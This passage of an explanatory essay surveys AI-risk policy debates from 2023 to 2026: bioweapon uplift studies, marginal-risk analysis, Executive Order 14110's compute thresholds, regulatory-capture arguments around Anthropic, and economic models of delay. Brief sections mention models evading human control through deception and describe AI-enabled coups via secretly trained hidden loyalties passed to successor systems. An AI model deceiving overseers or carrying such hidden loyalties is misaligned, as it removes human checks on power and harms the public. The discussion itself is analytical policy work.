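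Neither study included laboratory work, which may be the greater obstacle. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Only 36 used a biological weapon, and the median death toll in those attacks was zero. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed because its members did not understand the bacterium they were working with. Sceptics take this as evidence that the work is very hard. Amodei would say that a chatbot might supply that understanding. Testing this requires an experiment with real laboratory tasks, and researchers did not report a large randomised one until 2026.

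RAND presented its result as showing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might be an overstatement, because the study tested only planning. By 2025 RAND was publishing the opposite view about newer models. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide a motivated user, but they rely on examples and have no comparison group using only the internet. The 2024 studies are decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 gave would-be attackers little help, but they could not refute Amodei's warning, which was about 2025 and 2026.

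### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned the comparison with existing tools into a general method with six steps. They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The table shows how they apply the method to attackers who use a model to search for flaws in software.

| Step | Question | Answer for software flaws, early 2024 |
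|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individual hackers, small groups or states would automate the search for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: attackers have automated tools and need to find only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own searches |
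| 4. Marginal risk | What is the evidence that open models add to it? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Could defenders respond to the added risk? | Yes, because models also help them test code and detect attacks |
| 6. Assumptions | What has to be true for these answers to hold? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not tip the balance |

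Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same method, however, they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop, and share the adapted version with people who have no technical skill. Such images had already done clear harm. They judged six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined too incomplete to show that open models made matters worse, though they did not call those studies wrong.

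The last row of the table is the most outdated. Models have become far better at finding flaws, and defenders will keep better access to a tool like Mythos Preview only if somebody restricts who else can use it. The low estimate for open models therefore depends partly on developers keeping their strongest models closed.

Another difficulty with the method is that its baseline moves. Each new model is compared with what people can already get, including earlier models, so ten releases might each add too little risk to look alarming but together add a lot. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available in a fixed year, such as 2022. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method cannot anticipate unknown dangers and does not weigh risks against benefits.

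Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies that develop or host open models, want evidence of added risk before governments restrict such models. Supporters of access control reply that release is irreversible, so developers should have to show that a model is safe before they publish it. In early 2024, there was too little evidence to satisfy either demand.

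### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks, even if its developer had added safeguards. The order's three examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two concern misuse, while the third comes from the runaway-capability position.

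Officials could not easily tell which models met this definition, so the order set temporary thresholds based on training compute. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

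Companies had to tell the government how they protected their weights and what their safety tests had found, though Mouton and colleagues note that companies did not have to publish the findings. The order did not require a licence or prevent anyone from releasing a model. It also covered very little at first. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

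Compute is only a rough proxy for danger because it measures the effort put into a model rather than the model's abilities. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and Epoch AI's researchers have estimated that for language models it halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model crosses the threshold, another developer could match it with an eighth of the compute and report nothing. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, give it tools, let it reason for longer, or train a small model on a large one's answers. A narrow program can be dangerous at any size, and Urbina's program would have fallen far below every threshold. The much lower threshold for biological data addressed only part of that problem.

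Training runs of this size are easy to measure in advance, and they cost so much that students and small firms are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The threshold therefore works reasonably well for deciding which models to examine, as long as nobody treats a model below it as safe. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 used the same figure of 10²⁶.

The order also asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its report in July 2024, after considering marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the open models then available, or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew. A week earlier, Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1. Its largest version, the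 strongest open model at the time, had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which was still below the reporting threshold.

The NTIA's advice to monitor was reasonable given the evidence, but monitoring helps only if officials spot a danger before someone publishes the weights. They might do so by watching closed models, which open ones have tended to match within a year or so. Companies would then have to keep telling the government what their closed models can do. On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that required them to report this. The order had never given officials a say in who could use a model, so that decision stayed with the companies.

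## 2023 to 2026: the argument that alarm concentrates power

Some opponents of AI regulation care less about what a model can do than about who decides how people may use it. They argue that warnings of catastrophe persuade governments to require licences and to restrict what developers may publish. Large companies can comply with such rules, but small firms and open-weight developers often can't, so a few companies or governments end up controlling AI. Supporters of this argument must also assume, though they don't always say so, that this outcome would be worse than whatever the rules prevent.

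This argument gets stronger the more powerful one expects AI to become, and it does not depend on AI being harmless. If AI were a modest technology, a monopoly over it would be a routine problem for competition authorities.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists wanted people to drink less and made the moral case for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they made more money on a day without legal competitors.

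Andreessen applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers stand to profit from restrictions. The bootleggers he describes are mainly the heads of AI companies, who could become a cartel that the government protects from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expects the bootleggers to win, and gives banking as his example. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers promised to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks grew bigger under the new rules.

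Banking is a less clear example than he suggests. Few new American banks opened after the crisis, as his theory predicts. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2014 that at least three quarters of the decline in new banks would have happened without any new rules, because the economy was weak and interest rates were low.

Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, is a better example of how rules can concentrate a market even when nobody wants them to. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week of the law taking effect, use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the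 change had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising.

Yandle's theory explains how honest campaigners can bring about a result they would hate. It is less useful for judging whether a particular rule is good, because someone profits from almost every rule. Seat belt makers gained from laws requiring seat belts, and the belts still saved lives.

### The licence that never came

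In May 2023 Sam Altman gave critics their best example of a bootlegger, their term for someone who supports regulation because he stands to profit from it. He told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Later that month, Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, also wanted a regulator, but warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies so heavily that only the big ones survived.

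The dispute became angrier in October, just before the Bletchley summit. Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. He called licensing a "colossally dumb" idea. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve their own firms. He told Max Tegmark that if Tegmark's warnings succeeded, the result would be a real catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI".

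Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which did not fit Ng's account. Ng could answer that he was talking about companies, not about Hinton. But Ng also had a financial interest, since he invested in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which published its model weights and had much to lose from licensing. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave hardly anyone in the dispute. Such an interest is a good reason to check what someone says, but a company can profit from warning about AI and still be right about the danger.

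The argument's first prediction has mostly failed so far. The US government never introduced a licence, and even President Biden's executive order only required reports. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and, for the largest models, testing, but developers don't need a licence to train a model, and the Act exempts many open models from some duties. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If he wanted licensing to keep out competitors, he abandoned it when OpenAI had more to protect than ever. By September 2026, however, he agreed with Amodei that development should slow.

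Size thresholds also weaken the claim that rules must drive small firms out of business. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety practices, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a threshold does not solve the problem for open-weight developers. Publishing a model's weights means giving up control of the model, so a rule that requires developers to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would force even a very rich company to choose between openness and compliance. This is the best-supported part of the argument, but it applies much more to some rules, such as a duty to withdraw a model, than to others, such as a duty to publish test results.

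### The case for openness

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the most careful version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering a paper in which researchers at AI companies and universities proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, whose maker cannot guarantee that no buyer will do harm with it. If the law requires such a guarantee before release, developers will keep their weights private. The company's staff will still have the full model, as will any government that can demand a copy and anyone who steals one. Everyone else will get a limited service. The more powerful the model, the bigger the gap between these groups and the more reason ambitious people have to obtain the weights. Howard concludes that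 if AI is powerful enough to threaten society, restricting it could produce a dangerous imbalance of power. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development alone. He compares this to the Enlightenment's decision to spread literacy, education and the vote instead of relying on an elite.

The comparison with literacy leaves out the main worry about misuse. A person who learns to read may write something harmful, but they cannot kill millions of people before anyone responds. Howard's approach works best where many well-meaning people can outdo a few attackers who have the same tools. That may be true of software, but it is much less likely with an engineered virus.

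On 31 October 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including LeCun and Ng. The signatories accept that people can abuse open models but say the same is true of closed ones. They describe the belief that tight proprietary control is the only protection as "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They want openness because it lets independent researchers study models, lets the public hold companies to account, and makes it easier for new companies to compete. They also warn that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. They accuse nobody of bad faith, although Ng and LeCun did so elsewhere that same week. They don't say what a developer should do with a model that is too dangerous to publish.

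In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) comes closer to answering that. Ramez Naam is a technologist and novelist who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and worked at Microsoft for thirteen years. He thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI, and he would rather have many competing systems than a few under tight control. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He notes that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils, and said the Church must therefore keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks the pope had reason to fear for the Church but not for anyone else.

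Naam sees no natural monopoly in language models of the kind that operating systems produced, because customers can easily switch from one model to another. He thinks several competing closed companies are much safer than one, and that open weights add further protection. He also wants people to check each company's AI with AIs from other companies. He expects computer break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do, but thinks defenders will win in the long run. He adds that many current attacks come from people who have bypassed the safeguards on closed models.

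Naam said that to change his mind, he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". His position therefore depends on the argument about runaway capability. Yudkowsky already believes that a model could pose such a risk, so Naam's arguments about monopolies and popes should not persuade him. Naam's condition also leaves out people who use a model to make a weapon, because it concerns only a model acting alone. Checking AIs with other AIs is useful only if they fail in different ways. Companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same text, so the models may share some faults.

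### Who lobbied for what

Large companies' lobbying on the main American and European proposals is mostly evidence against the claim that they were using fear to get rules that protect them.

| Proposal | Companies and investors broadly in favour | Companies and investors opposed, or seeking weaker rules |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for the strongest models, 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | IBM, a16z |
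| EU duties for general-purpose models, 2022 to 2023 | None of the largest developers | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk of xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | The Consumer Technology Association and other trade groups |

While Altman was publicly asking for regulation in 2023, TIME obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Such lobbying is a kind of regulatory capture, but it would produce weak rules instead of high barriers to entry.

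Experts on AI policy, too, are more worried about weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about how industry might capture regulation in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. The concern about agenda-setting partly supports Ng and LeCun, because talk of extinction could be one way to set an agenda. However, the interviews record what informed people believe and cannot establish how often capture happens.

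In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections. It began with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It supports candidates who want a single, light national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest models. Meta set up funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, about a sixth of Leading the Future's reported total, to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Musk alone put almost $500 million into helping Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, though not specifically over AI, according to L.A. Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026).

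People who warn about AI also have rich supporters. In a hostile column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists who cover AI in major newsrooms. His money also supports many of the organisations that study AI risk. That is a fair reason to scrutinise their work, as it is with a16z's.

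The most persistent accusation of regulatory capture concerns Anthropic, the large developer most willing to support binding rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026, after leaving that post, he was attacking a plan for a testing body that he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said the delays would let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, also records that in May 2025 Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry that people were exaggerating without evidence.

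404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Amodei answered the first attack in a statement stressing Anthropic's support for start-ups. He said many start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic wants to crush companies that build on Claude, but it does not address competitors that give away their weights. Wilcox argues that Anthropic's business depends on closed models, and on this point at least, its commercial interest does coincide with its stated fear of open-weight misuse.

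The large companies also do not lobby as a group, as a cartel presumably would. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

### Concentration without regulation

AI was already a concentrated industry before anyone regulated it. Training GPT-4 required no licence, but few organisations could afford it. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that multiplies the cost by about eighty in five years. In April 2024 Britain's competition authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments in the industry involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

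This refutes the idea that leaving AI unregulated would keep it in many hands. It does not show that regulation is harmless, because companies a little behind the leaders can spend much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 cost less than $6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. It published the weights, so other companies could build on the model without paying for that run. A rule against publishing weights would remove one of the few pressures on the leading companies. But governments can reduce concentration directly by blocking mergers, or by paying for computing power that universities and small firms can use.

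### When concentrated power is the catastrophe

Some safety researchers agree with Howard about the danger and consider it one of the worst that AI could bring. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove a check on power that people rarely notice. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, the dictator would no longer need their cooperation. This might happen in three ways. A head of state or a company could openly make its AI workforce loyal to one person. Someone could secretly train a hidden loyalty into a system, which might then pass it on to the systems it helped to build,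 including military ones. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

The paper recommends rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, outside audits to look for hidden loyalties, and strong security. It also recommends giving several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities, so that none has an overwhelming advantage. The scenarios are hypothetical and require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind.

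If they are right, fear of concentrated power is a reason to support some kinds of regulation. An audit for hidden loyalties limits what the head of an AI company can do, whereas a licence that only three companies can get makes those three more powerful. Whether alarm concentrates power therefore depends on which rules governments choose, and LeCun was wrong to call the result inevitable.

He was right that some proposals would concentrate power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considered whether civilisation might need near-total surveillance to survive if it invented a weapon that anyone could make, though he did not recommend building such a system now. In November 2026, Dossier published a polemic arguing that Anthropic and its safety-minded critics both want central control. It cites a treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute proposed, which would gather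 all AI chips into declared facilities and restrict some research. It also cites a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI for an international consortium with the world's only project to build general AI. Soares would answer that under a ban nobody has superintelligence, so nobody can rule with it. But inspectors who could find every advanced chip would still have great power, and supporters of a treaty need to explain who would check them.

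### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026, people who had spent years attacking one another came together over the argument about power. Anthropic's initial public offering that month raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

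The signatories include Nate Soares and Steven Pinker, who thinks fear of a power-hungry machine is a mistake. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Émile Torres, one of that movement's best-known critics, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thinks the wording is vague enough for almost anyone to sign. Verdon worries that Anthropic will lock its competitors into safety rules, which is close to the opposite of Soares's worry.

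The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The company had defended its record in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. It claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that avoiding the risks depends on the choices of the people building AI.

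Anthropic does profit from the process it warns about. According to Mint, its filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that the same filing acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on whether a cautious company does more good by leading the AI race than by staying out of it. Elmore says in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic does harm by leading, because it has made people believe that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

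The charge about weaker pledges is also largely accurate. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if competitors went ahead. In February 2026 the company dropped this commitment, arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It now says it would consider a delay if it led its rivals and judged that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promised public risk reports every three to six months. The signatories call the change quiet, which is unfair because Anthropic published the new policy and its co-founder Jared Kaplan defended it in a TIME interview.

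The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of resisting SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and of privately wanting federal rules to override state ones. Exame notes that Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs without formally endorsing it, and supported SB 53 the following year. The centre replies that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices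 and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would settle for.

Sacks says Anthropic wants rules so strict that competitors cannot survive them, while the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic has lobbied to weaken rules. Both could be partly right if Anthropic favours rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. But Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, and a company that only wanted the highest possible barrier to competitors would have endorsed the bill without them.

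Hendrycks also says that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but would not sign it for fear of losing funding or their relationship with Anthropic. He does not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is true, a company can become powerful enough to silence its critics even without a licensing law.

Outside investors may also have little power to overrule Anthropic's leaders. Exame reports that an independent trust can elect most of the company's board, and Dossier cites reports that the founders have kept 50.1% of the votes. These arrangements may, however, protect the company's mission from the stock market.

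On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law that states could make stricter and that would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed its rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Both provisions would leave Anthropic more exposed to regulators and courts, so they are hard to explain as pure self-interest. But the proposal places no burden on Anthropic until Congress acts on it, and it also includes compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, which Sacks had objected to in August.

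## 2023 to 2026: the argument from the cost of caution

A safety rule can do more harm than good even if it treats every company fairly. Critics of caution name four harms: AI's benefits arrive later, companies spend money on compliance, a country that slows down may fall behind a rival such as China, and people may ignore the next warning after one false alarm.

The harm done by delay depends on the policy. A ten-year halt could postpone a great deal of medical progress, while a duty to publish a safety plan would postpone almost nothing and mainly take up the time of the people who write it. Opponents of a modest rule often cite the harm a halt would do, which makes the rule look far more harmful than it is.

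### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen made the angriest version of the argument about delay in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, where he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that letting people die for lack of it was "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his examples of deaths that AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics. Axios thought he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped there, but he went on to list "existential risk" and "risk management" among the ideas he considered enemies.

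About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. A year's delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
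|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points |

Slow adoption of the new treatments by hospitals makes little difference. A year's delay moves the whole schedule back by a year, so people still lose one year of the full benefit, only later. The table's equal weighting of a death at 85 and a death at 5 matters more. If each prevented death gave someone 15 more years, and extinction took 40 years from each living person, the middle figure would fall to 0.14 points. But if AI also reversed ageing, a person who died just before it arrived might lose centuries, and the figure would rise again.

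The hardest number to find is how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Suppose each year of research removes a tenth of the risk. A year's delay would then cut a 5% risk, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, by half a percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay in the middle row. It would cut a 1% risk by a tenth of a point, which is not enough. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, and a year in which companies simply waited might not reduce the risk at all.

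Counting future generations makes delay look much better, because people not yet born would never live if humanity died out, but would lose little if AI came a year later. If the population stayed at its present size for another thousand years and people lived to 80, about 100 billion more people would be born. Adding them to the 8.2 billion people alive today lowers the middle figure from 0.37 points to about 0.03.

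### Threats that AI might remove

Once future generations count for that much, the main harm from delay is another year of exposure to other dangers that could end humanity, such as engineered pandemics, rather than deaths from disease. Advanced AI might help to prevent those dangers. On this argument, building AI could lower the total risk of extinction even if AI itself is dangerous.

McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is small. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder looks for the best time to stop waiting and deploy AGI. He concludes that humanity should wait as long as another year removes more risk from AI than it adds from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily it could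 be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, since safety work might become too slow to be worth waiting for.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord guessed that engineered pandemics had about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and AI about 1 in 10. Spread evenly over the century, the pandemic risk is roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if AI would eliminate that risk, delaying AI by a year would lower the combined risk if the delay cut the risk from AI by slightly more than 0.03 points. Ord's figures are personal judgements, but they would have to be very different for pandemics to be a good reason to hurry.

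It is also unclear whether AI would reduce the danger from pandemics, since the same biological knowledge can help both attackers and vaccine makers, and may help attackers sooner. Better air filtration and early detection of new diseases would also help and don't require superintelligence. The argument is much stronger for specialised medical and defensive tools than for building the most general system as fast as possible.

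### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with an AI that raises growth from the usual 2% a year to 10%, but has some chance of killing everyone each year people use it.

Under his rule, people should keep using the AI as long as the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year, is lower than the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. For the average American, this multiple is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000.

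If the annual risk is 1%, the second number is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, and people should go ahead. As they get richer, they value life more, and they should stop once a year of it is worth ten times what they consume in a year. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, which economists call logarithmic utility, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the second number is only 5, and they should never start. Jones says that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

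Most economists think the value of extra money falls faster than in the logarithmic case. They measure how fast it falls with a number called γ (gamma), which is 1 in that case. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, an infinitely rich person's wellbeing would be only a sixth higher than the average American's is today. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction in total.

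In a second version, people face the risk only once, when they switch the AI on. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, justifies a much larger one, because people would be risking their lives for the chance to live longer. The economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medical benefits. The first column is the relevant one for anyone who doubts that AI will greatly lengthen lives.

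Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7% to about 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. A cutoff of 29% does not justify accepting a 29% risk today if five years of work would reduce it to 5%. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added growth without AI and the possibility of a pause. Growth without AI weakens the case for a large gamble because people would get richer anyway. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error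 in the code that calculated the best length of pause, and the corrected code showed that pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later assumed that someone will build AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of his scenarios, even with no value placed on future generations. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari praises the paper as bold but points to "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. The most uncertain input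 is probably how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make philosophers take extinction from AI seriously, so his 2026 paper in favour of moving fairly quickly surprised many readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because everyone now alive will die of something, and about 170,000 people die every day.

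He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

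Bostrom next considers delay, which is mostly what people who want more caution want. Here he assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research progresses, while people keep dying at the usual rate. His formula gives the following waits.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
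| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

There is usually little point in waiting when safety improves very slowly, and no need to wait long when it improves very quickly. The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety improves slowly, but fast enough to be worth waiting for.

These waits are too short because Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years but puts too many deaths in the early years. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than he assumes. With realistic death rates, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about ten years.

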